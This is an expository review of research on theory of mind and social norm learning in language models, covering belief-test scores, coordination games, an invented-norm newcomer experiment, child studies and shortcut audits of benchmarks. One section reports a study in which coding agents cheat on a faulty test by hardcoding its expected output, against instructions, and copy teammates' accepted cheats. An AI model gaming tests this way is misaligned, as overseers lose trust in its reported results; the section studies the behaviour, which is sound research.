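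De Haan and colleagues also cite reasoning models' higher average scores on existing tests. On one of these, a reworded version of ToMi, the averages hide the same kind of swing that demonstrations produced in BigToM. The figures come from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others, and all the models are OpenAI's. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long a model reasons.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
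|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

As o3-mini reasoned longer, it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, while its average stayed almost the same. It apparently became more inclined to attribute false beliefs, whether or not the story supported them. Longer reasoning does not always have this effect, since the full version of o1 improved its true-belief score from 37% to 49% with more effort. With paired scoring, o1-preview could get at most 36%, slightly less than GPT-4o's maximum of 38.5%.

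Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without extended reasoning. They used three benchmarks. HiToM goes up to questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks, ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. In the table, the first score in each pair is for the model without extended reasoning.

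| Test | GPT-4o / o3 | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | Qwen3-8B, off / on | Qwen3-32B, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 60.7% / 74.7% | 69.4% / 54.9% | 55.8% / 48.1% | 58.6% / 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 82.2% / 81.7% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 73.2% / 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 79.7% / 81.8% | 76.3% / 80.1% | 67.4% / 72.9% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench and hurt every pair on ToMATO, though some differences were small. Results on HiToM were mixed, and Gong and colleagues found that longer reasoning often made performance worse there. o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest, and R1's wrong answers were mostly long, peaking at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

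A limit on response length may explain some of this. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so many of R1's long wrong answers may have been cut off before R1 reached a conclusion. They also tried stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer at once. Its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, higher than in either of its usual modes. Too much reasoning may have confused the model, as they believe, or the score may have risen just because a forced answer is more likely to be right than no answer.

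They also found that R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM when the questions did not list possible answers. They concluded from the models' written reasoning that, when given options, the models looked for the most plausible one instead of working out who believed what. A limit on length does not obviously explain this result, which suggests that multiple-choice tests can lead even models that reason at length to take shortcuts.

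The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ullman's stories are short and contain a trap, which a model is more likely to detect if it reasons for longer. The hardest HiToM questions require many steps, any of which can go wrong. The studies also tested mostly different models. Both included R1, but de Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, while Gong and colleagues tested OpenAI's earlier o3 and o4-mini. Neither result is decisive. Reasoning raised Claude's score by three marks on a 14-question test, and Gong and colleagues' comparison may partly have measured which models could finish in time.

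### Using beliefs in games

In story tests, the model answers questions about somebody else's beliefs, but in a game it has to act on what it thinks the other player will do. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared models with 251 people in two such games, using data from August to October 2025. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm designed to anticipate how its choices would affect the player. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication, and GPT-5 scored higher than people did.

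GPT-5 had some advantages unrelated to inferring what other players think. People had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5 could reason before each move. Its prompt also included the choices made so far, which people had to remember. A matched comparison would give people the same record and more time.

The other models did much worse than people in the employment game until Sohail and colleagues told them to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff then rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, and it predicted the employer's moves better than chance. But the instruction also helped DeepSeek's model, which predicted no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which predicted worse than chance. Their payoffs rose by 7 and 8 points. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so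 the instruction may have helped partly by making these models less repetitive. A higher payoff in such a game is therefore weak evidence of better social reasoning unless the predictions also improve.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a game in which two players must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "day". If each knows the other's job, the sensible choice is "herbs". If the chef knows the gardener's job but the gardener doesn't know the chef's, and both are aware of this, the chef should choose "spade" to accommodate the gardener. If neither knows the other's job, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "day", which has no link to either job.

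Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models, which were smaller, had trouble even when only one job was unknown. Typically, the player who knew both jobs failed to take into account that the other player didn't.

These are good tests of keeping one's own knowledge separate from someone else's, and the answers can't be recalled from a familiar plot. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ten scenarios, which may have made the links between words and jobs especially clear to it. The expected answers also come from an argument about what rational players would do. In the third situation, a chef who is unsure why the list contains those words might reasonably pick something other than "day", so it would help to know what people choose. OpenAI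 and Google have since released stronger models, so the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 get wrong.

### The same answers or the same computation

Whether high scores or strange failures matter more depends on what it means to have the skill. Some researchers require only that a model give the same answers as people, while others also require that it reach them by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues distinguish an even stricter requirement, that this computation be a theory, meaning a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions. A person can use such a model in reverse to infer a belief from an action.

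Strachan's results mostly support the claim that models give the same answers as people, while Ullman's changes challenge the claim that they reach those answers in the same way, so both can be right about the same model. De Haan and colleagues deliberately ignore this distinction and treat a model that acts as if it had the skill as having it. That is reasonable for someone choosing a customer-service assistant, provided that the tests resemble the job. However, how a model gets its answers matters a great deal for predicting its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

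In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means understanding what people mean beyond what they literally say. Across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Better models tend to be better at everything, which could produce such a correlation, but theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores more accurately than scores on general language tests did.

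The researchers then searched 20 of the models for internal units that responded differently to stories that require reasoning about minds than to matched stories that do not. One story, in which Tom's keys are moved while he is out running, was paired with one in which a printed bus timetable goes out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. The researchers switched off the units with the largest differences, at most 1% of the total, and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of units that showed little difference.

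Switching off the units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than in the comparison condition. This suggests that the two abilities share some mechanisms, but what those mechanisms do is less certain. The drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the drop on general language tests. Switching off the same units also harmed the models' ability to track moving objects about as much as it harmed their social reasoning. The shared mechanisms may therefore do something more basic than represent beliefs, such as tracking where people and objects are. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

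Another approach is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, reasoned that anyone with a theory of how minds work should apply it in the same way to different subjects. They gave a May 2024 version of GPT-4o two sets of questions with the same logical structure. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. The prompt describes what fruit he likes and what he believes each container holds, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. If he likes only oranges and thinks the box holds apples and the basket oranges, he should walk to the basket.

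The second set replaces the containers with two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with the genres action and romance. Each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents in the first set has a counterpart in the second. In both sets, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a simple model of human reasoning than with versions of that model that ignored beliefs, desires or effort. Yet the correlation between its predictions in the two sets was only 0.48. When GPT-4o worked backwards from an action, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two sets, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for desires was only 0.18.

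Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with each other. They asked it to use Jason's action to infer what he believed or wanted, then checked whether it would predict the same action from that belief or desire. It did not do so reliably, even within one set of questions. They concluded that GPT-4o has no abstract or consistent theory of mind.

The low correlation between fruit and films is somewhat weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears. Fifty steps take less than a minute, whereas the later film means more than an hour of extra waiting, so a sensible person might predict different choices. According to the model of human reasoning, "box" is the right answer to 85% of the fruit questions, so the correlation depends heavily on the few remaining cases and on small differences in confidence. The researchers deliberately did not use human answers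 as their standard, because a machine might have a coherent theory of mind unlike ours. But some human scores would still show how much consistency to expect.

Checking GPT-4o against itself is more persuasive because it does not depend on whether walking and waiting are equally tiresome. It also avoids the choice between matching answers and matching computations, since it requires only behaviour but can rule out a single theory, human or otherwise, having produced all the answers. Ullman's transparent bag was an earlier, small example. GPT-3.5's most likely answers implied that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate and that she is delighted to find popcorn in it, which can't both be true.

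## Learning an invented social rule by watching others

Testing whether a language model can learn a social rule by watching others works better with an invented rule than with a common one like taking off shoes at the door, which the model has probably learned in training. Suppose a household expects guests to knock on the table before sitting down, a rule that nobody has written about. If the model is given a description of one guest knocking and infers that the next guest should too, it must have learned the rule from that description.

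A model can follow even an invented rule by accident. If a group requires every message to have at least three paragraphs, a model that always writes four will comply without having learned the rule. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the model complies before it has seen anyone else follow the rule.

### Children who see an action once

Psychologists gave young children tests of this sort long before anyone tried them on language models. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, showed 64 three-year-olds some odd objects, such as a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block and a suction head. An adult used the suction head to push the block along the board until it fell into the gutter. The child then had a turn. Finally Max, a hand puppet who had been "asleep" during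 the demonstration, got the block into the gutter by lifting the board. The adult never said that there was a right way to do it.

Half the children saw an adult who called them by name and made eye contact, while the others saw a stranger busy at a separate table, but this made no difference. Children objected to Max's method more often when the adult had handled the objects confidently, as if he had done this before, than when he had looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up on the spot. On average, they objected in 2.47 of the four tasks in the first case and 1.13 in the second. Some used the language of rules ("No! It does not go like this!"), while others gave orders or pointed at the tool that Max had left out.

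Children were also more likely to copy the confident adult exactly, so perhaps they protested only because they disliked seeing Max do something different from what they had done. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tasks in which a child had copied the adult exactly. In these tasks, children still protested more often after a confident demonstration (70%) than after an improvised one (42%).

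Schmidt, Butler and others extended this work in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, three-year-olds saw an adult act deliberately for their benefit, deliberately but not for their benefit, or apparently by accident. A puppet then got the same result in a different way. The children protested more after either kind of deliberate action than after the accidental one. Schmidt and Butler's team called the children "promiscuous normativists" because they inferred norms when the adult had done nothing to indicate one.

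By adult standards, the children were often wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* describes them as inferring norms "where adults see none". Even in the 2011 experiment, 17 of the 32 children who saw the adult improvise corrected Max at least once. For *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (2026), Wolf, Iva and colleagues asked children to invent their own way of playing with a toy. Five-year-olds who had invented and played the game alone protested about as often when a puppet played it "wrong" as those who had invented it with others. Three-year-olds also protested, but less often.

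A child might protest without having grasped a norm. Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that normative behaviour depends partly on general-purpose processes that people share with many other species. On such an account, a child might object to Max because he did something surprising. The 2011 comparison cannot rule this out, because an adult who seems to know what he is doing also gives the child a firmer expectation of what comes next. However, surprise doesn't easily explain why a child would say "It does not go like this."

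Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, distinguish expecting that people will do something from thinking that they ought to. They regard a child's spontaneous correction of other people as very good evidence that the child thinks they ought to. Copying is weaker evidence, because a toddler can move a pawn one square forward without knowing that there are rules. This limits what the experiments on language models can show, because they have mostly measured whether a model follows the rule and not whether it holds others to it.

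Children also copy steps that achieve nothing, which psychologists call over-imitation. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual procedure, in which an adult performs a pointless action and then one that produces a reward. Most children copy both, and they often criticise a puppet who leaves out the pointless one. However, preschoolers in a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others copied unnecessary actions less when copying had a material cost. In other experiments, children kept copying at considerable cost when an adult presented the action as the goal.

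### A newcomer that has to work out the rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a language model has to learn an invented norm to gain access to a group. The established members are two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the newcomer is Google's even smaller Gemma-3 4B. The three models work through 50 hard exam questions. Each gives a first answer, then revises it over three rounds of debate in light of the others' reasoning.

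The members know the norm and always follow it. If the newcomer's latest message also follows it, the newcomer receives their reasoning, which usually improves its answers. If the message breaks the norm, the newcomer receives only the words "No response." Nobody tells the newcomer what it did wrong. It mostly watches the others at first, then takes part more often with each question, and takes part in every round of the last one.

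Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 norms. Thirty-eight concern ordinary features of a message, such as including a check mark, using the word "true" exactly twice or opening with "Great question!" The other ten require made-up words, for instance beginning every message with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal".

In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of its last ten discussions and nothing else to help it find the norm. The newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues report that this memory-only version largely failed to follow norms even with a Claude Sonnet model.

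They then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it, and tried four designs:

- Direct Edit receives transcripts of earlier conversations and edits the draft to match the way people communicate in them.
- Infer + Edit first writes a one- or two-sentence description of the norm, then edits the draft to fit it.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe about the norm and how they enforce it, and revises its guess after each discussion.
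- Contrastive compares messages from members with messages from the newcomer that met with silence, and looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference.

Direct Edit, the only design that never states a rule, did best, with the newcomer following the norm 61% of the time. Infer + Edit averaged 27% across three models, but the results differed enormously between them. Theory of Mind did particularly well on norms about symbols, while Contrastive learned some norms extremely well and others not at all. The table shows how much the results depended on the model that ran the component.

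| Model running the component | All norms, all designs | Inserting one thing | Repeating a word | All norms, Infer + Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 83.2% | 52.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 51.9% | 19.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.5% | 46.7% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

Models seem to have had most difficulty with carrying out the norms. Their average success rate was 61% on norms that required a small local change, such as adding a symbol. The rate was 42% for using a word at least a certain number of times, 17% for using it an exact number of times, and 15% for replacing "and" with "drendal" throughout. A model might correctly infer that the group says "drendal" and still write "and" once, which would count as a failure.

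Some results are hard to explain in social terms. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a norm of beginning its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent norm for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. With Contrastive, it learned to include a star symbol but never learned to include a star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that details such as how the model breaks up a word, or which examples it happened to see, can matter as much as the norm's complexity.

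They conclude that models need an explicit component for reasoning about norms. But at least part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, because the prompts differ in how much they reveal about the norm. The memory-only newcomer is encouraged to restart the conversation if others seem unwilling to engage, but its instructions don't mention matching their style. In Infer + Edit, the newcomer is told that some agents follow a criterion and will be unhelpful to anyone who doesn't, and in Direct Edit it is asked for a message consistent with the observed patterns. A model that fails without this information may not have realised that there was a norm to look for. That is a social failing, since people entering a strange group usually suspect that it has rules, but a narrower one than being unable to work out the rule.

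The memory-only newcomer may also have had fewer and fewer examples of the norm to learn from, just as it had to take part more often. Its memory covered ten discussions, and when it broke the norm, it received silence instead of a message that followed the norm.

The norms also differ in how new they are. Many chatbots already open with "Great question!" and include numbered steps, and the norm with the highest success rate among the individual results the study lists, at 66%, was to write at least three paragraphs. The norms with made-up words are a cleaner test because they could not have come from pretraining. The components succeeded in inserting a made-up word at a fixed place about 45% of the time, so they had learned something from the group. But they had seen many examples by then, and the experiment does not show what they would have inferred from one.

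No people took this test, and perfect compliance may be too high a standard. The nearest comparison with adults comes from *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026), in which people learned invented procedures for choosing parking spaces in pairs. They read a description of a procedure and practised until they could predict the choices it implied. When both partners had learned the same procedure and could talk halfway through, 59% of pairs used it faithfully. The task differs too much from editing messages to compare scores directly, but these adults had received a description of their norm, and the newcomer never received one.

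### Copying habits that nobody requires

Wynn and colleagues next gave the established members some personal habits as well as the norm. In one example, the group required a lightning-bolt emoji, while individual members also used a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer could omit the personal habits without penalty. The Theory of Mind component correctly identified the lightning bolt, but it described the norm as requiring all four in every response.

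The components that followed the norm best generally also copied the most habits. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which track when the group withholds its reasoning, over-imitated somewhat less than the others, though Contrastive once identified "velmish" as the required item when the group required a star.

Copying everything can be reasonable. An extra star does no harm, while leaving out something the group requires means losing access to the group's reasoning. A sensible newcomer will therefore include the star if there is any real chance that it is compulsory. Once admitted, the newcomer can find out which of its four additions earned it a reply only by leaving them out one at a time and seeing when the others stop replying.

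Over-imitation in Direct Edit is especially weak evidence that models fail to understand norms, because the instructions were to match the patterns in the transcripts, and personal habits are patterns too. The Contrastive results are stronger evidence, because the task there was to find the minimal rule separating accepted messages from rejected ones, so any answer that included a harmless habit was wrong.

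Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would be more selective if copying used up a limited word count. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a sentence for every letter of the alphabet and setting out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. Both the newcomer and the added component were told about the limit. A selective learner would follow the norm without copying the wordy habits.

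Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and component. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, both fell by more than half under every design. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models' apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. They contrast this with the children who copied less when copying left them worse off.

The drop is good evidence that these systems handled the trade-off badly, but weaker evidence that they could not tell the norm from the habits. A sonnet can use up most of the 200 words and leave no room for the answer or the required symbol, so a model that understood which item was compulsory but planned its message badly would produce the same result. It would help to have the editing model first list what the group requires and what is optional, and to score that list separately. The written descriptions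 from the cheaper version suggest that many lists would be wrong.

Comparing the models with children is also difficult. The children handled real objects and could see that an action was pointless, whereas nothing about a lightning bolt makes it more useful than a star. The children in the protest experiments also enforced actions that an adult had apparently just made up, so they were far from selective about norms. Models that treat a member's star as compulsory make much the same mistake, but they have not shown that they can drop the star when it becomes expensive.

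### Agents that see a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) systematically varied the number of examples, starting from none, in an experiment on cheating. Vaid gave programming problems to AI agents, which are models that can read files, run programs and submit work. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a program might have to double a number, but the faulty test expects 7 when the input is 3. A correct program returns 6 and fails that test. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3.

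The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any problem they could not complete as specified. In the team versions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from none to three, with 78 agents for each number. The table shows how many agents cheated in each group.

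| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three OpenAI models, most of the increase came from the first example. But this differs from learning that a group says "gramblix", because cheating on tests is a familiar idea. The teammate's code was also for the same problem, so the agent could see a working solution and did not have to extend a rule to a new case.

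Vaid found signs that the example provided both a method and permission to use it. Among agents working alone, showing a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were shown no cheat but were given a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither. Agents also copied a cheat slightly more often when it came from a teammate (84 out of 84) than when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 out of 84). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, an accepted cheat shifted internal activity about halfway towards the pattern produced by telling the model outright that cheating was permitted.

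To test whether the behaviour carried over, Vaid gave gpt-5.6-luna agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. This is closer to generalisation, because the second problem required a new cheat. However, the first problem was still in the conversation, including the teammate's accepted code and the agents' own solutions.

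When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point gap has a standard error of about five points, so it could well be chance. The agents had apparently not acquired a lasting disposition that they could pass on in notes. They behaved differently while the example remained in the prompt, as would be expected from in-context learning. Both problems were also programming tasks with a faulty test, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent that cheats in this way would also, for instance, falsify an expense claim.

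Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Compliance alone cannot show whether Claude failed to pick up the group's norm or understood it and followed the explicit instruction anyway. A test of whether a model can read a norm should therefore also ask the model what the group accepts, particularly when a well-behaved agent ought to break the norm.

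### When the group rejects a behaviour

Vaid also tested the same cheat under different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or left unlabelled. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected, and Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection.

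That conclusion depends partly on what agents would have done without seeing the cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. In other experiments, the cheating rate among agents who saw no cheat ranged from zero to 44%, depending partly on whether the instructions mentioned that passing code would be accepted. The 34% could therefore reflect a large effect of the rejected example or no effect. The 68% after an audit is harder to explain this way because it is above the highest of those rates.

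Rejection was also a strange sanction in most of these experiments, because correct code failed the faulty test and the automatic system rejected it too. An agent that saw a cheat rejected had no reason to think honest code would do better, and the cheat at least passed the test.

In Wynn's experiment, obeying the norm did bring a reward, but the sanction was less informative than Vaid's labels. The newcomer could infer from "no response" that something was missing but not what it was, whereas Vaid's labels stood next to a particular piece of code. In both experiments, though, disapproval reduced copying without making it selective. The components that attended to silence copied fewer habits but still copied many, and the label "rejected" deterred some agents but not most.

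Written warnings worked better, at least before the group had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, the number who cheated fell from 61 out of 80 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. Such a message identifies the behaviour and explains what is wrong with it, so an agent has less to work out for itself.

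## Training on one social test and testing on another

The newcomers and coding agents in these experiments learned only from their prompts. Post-training changes a model's weights, which allows a stricter test of whether a skill is general. Researchers train a model on some sets of social questions until it does well on them, then test it on other sets without demonstrations. If the model has learned to track beliefs, it should improve on both, but if it has learned the quirks of its training questions, it should improve only on questions that share them.

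The test questions may differ from the training questions in their stories, their format or the depth of belief they ask about. "What does Noor think the jug contains?" is a first-order question, and "What does the colleague think Noor thinks the jug contains?" is a second-order one. HiToM, one of the tests that Gong and colleagues used to compare reasoning models, includes questions up to the fourth order.

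### A model that improved only at what it practised

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used three training sets. HiToM's stories come from a template in which people walk in and out of rooms and move objects. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what the others say. ExploreToM contains stories that its makers picked because language models got them wrong.

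Sarangi and Salam trained a copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of the three training sets, with 900 questions from each set. The model wrote its reasoning and then an answer. A program gave it 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format, so the reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense. The researchers kept a fourth set, OpenToM, for testing only. People also move objects in its stories, but some questions need an extra step, such as working out how full a character thinks a container is.

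The table shows the accuracy of the untrained model, under an instruction to reason step by step, and of four of the trained ones.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

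The models improved greatly on the tasks they were trained on but hardly at all on others. The seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. With about 600 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of two points, so even the best model may have gained nothing, although a ten-point gain would have been obvious.

The questions in the FANToM column have two possible answers, so the untrained model's 27% is far worse than guessing, and it was probably biased towards the wrong one. Training on FANToM may have raised the score to 91.5% partly by reversing that bias. Sarangi and Salam also tested the model on questions about the same conversations that required it to list everyone who knew a certain fact. The untrained model got 43.0% of these right and the one trained on FANToM got 40.9%, so what it had learned about the yes-or-no questions did not help it identify who knew what.

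### When four beliefs are easier than one

Sarangi and Salam also trained models on particular orders of belief in HiToM. The untrained model did worse on questions about higher orders, as expected, but the trained models often did not.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
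| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions without having trained on any. To work out what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks Mia thinks, a reader has to keep track of what each of them saw. Anyone who can do that for four people can do it for one, yet this model got more than a quarter of the first-order questions wrong. Even more strangely, the model that trained only on fourth-order questions saw its first-order score fall by 31 points. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models were exploiting patterns in HiToM's template that become more reliable as the questions get deeper.

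They did not identify the pattern, but Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found one in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* after getting the same puzzling result. After training on HiToM, their model scored over 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on lower-order ones. They checked the stories by hand and noticed that the answer was nearly always where the object had been when the first person named in the question left the room. For example, to answer where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a model can find where the beans were when Nathan left and ignore Emma and Jack. This rule correctly answers 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

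The rule works if Nathan left first, because he has no reason to think the others' beliefs have changed since. It should fail if Jack left earlier and Nathan then saw somebody move the beans, since Nathan would know that Jack had missed the move. HiToM apparently has very few questions like this. For a first-order question, the rule is close to ordinary belief tracking, so it counts as a shortcut mainly because it ignores everyone else in the chain.

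This also means the rule cannot explain all of Sarangi and Salam's results. A model that had learned the rule from fourth-order questions should also have done well on first-order ones, but theirs scored 35%. It must have learned something else, perhaps to name an early location, because the more people a question mentions, the sooner one of them is likely to have left.

### Auditing a test for shortcuts

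Zhong and colleagues turned their discovery into an audit and applied it to eight theory-of-mind datasets. First, they showed a language model a small, varied sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might give the answers away. They wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on questions outside the sample. If A is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing, or of always giving the most common answer if that is higher, they counted the rule as a shortcut when

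A − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference was statistically significant. They repeated the search three times.

A second check looked for giveaways in the wording. Let Z be a surface feature of an answer option, such as its length, and Y whether the option is correct. The share of the uncertainty about Y that disappears once Z is known is

I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

where I is the mutual information between the two and H is the entropy of Y. The result is 0 if the feature reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. Zhong and colleagues flagged a dataset if the average over several features reached 0.15.

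Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. OpenToM passed, as did the conversation-based ToMATO and two datasets that include video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. Sarangi and Salam had therefore trained on three datasets with shortcuts and tested on one in which the audit found none.

Some of the shortcuts are flaws in the tests. In one group of FANToM questions, whenever an option states that the text "does not provide" the information, the other option is correct. Other shortcuts are less serious. In ToMi, a program can correctly answer every question that includes "really" or "now" by naming the object's final container. But these are control questions about where the object really is, so they need no theory of mind, and naming the final container is the right way to answer them. For ExploreToM, Zhong and colleagues report that two rules, about which room or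 container the story mentions, reach 87% over a mixture of questions. An audit restricted to questions about beliefs would show more clearly how much of the social part a model can get right by shortcut.

There is better evidence that the flagged data do harm. Three ways of training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM each raised its score there from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, but lowered its score on HiToM from 43.6% to between 34% and 35%. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Other language models also rated the reasoning of one of these models for logical consistency, and its rating dropped from 4.5 out of 10 to 1.0 after training.

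### Training on cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues then used the four datasets that had passed to compare supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to give the correct answer at once, with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasoning first. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on new questions from their training dataset in every case, by 2 points on ToMATO, 6 on OpenToM, and between 6 and 9 on the sets with video.

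On OpenToM, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning only when the model wrote out its reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.1% with written reasoning and 78.7% without it, compared with 83.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues did not try supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, because good examples are expensive to collect. Their comparison therefore does not show whether a model could learn as much by imitating good reasoning as by being rewarded for its own.

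The transfer results are better evidence of whether the skill is general. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on material that differs from its training data.

| Training | Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
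| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The second-order gains are large, although these questions stayed harder here than the first-order ones, on which the models scored between 88% and 95%. But a model can get some second-order questions right while ignoring one of the two people. In one OpenToM story, Joseph comes back into the room and sees Sergio moving a banana. Does Joseph think that Sergio thinks the banana is in its original place? The answer is no, and it would also be no if the question were only about what Sergio thinks. Zhong and colleagues examined the mistakes that remained after training, and about half came from mixing up whose mind or which object the question was about, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. Scoring only the questions whose first-order and second-order readings have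 different answers would show how much of the gain depends on keeping track of both people.

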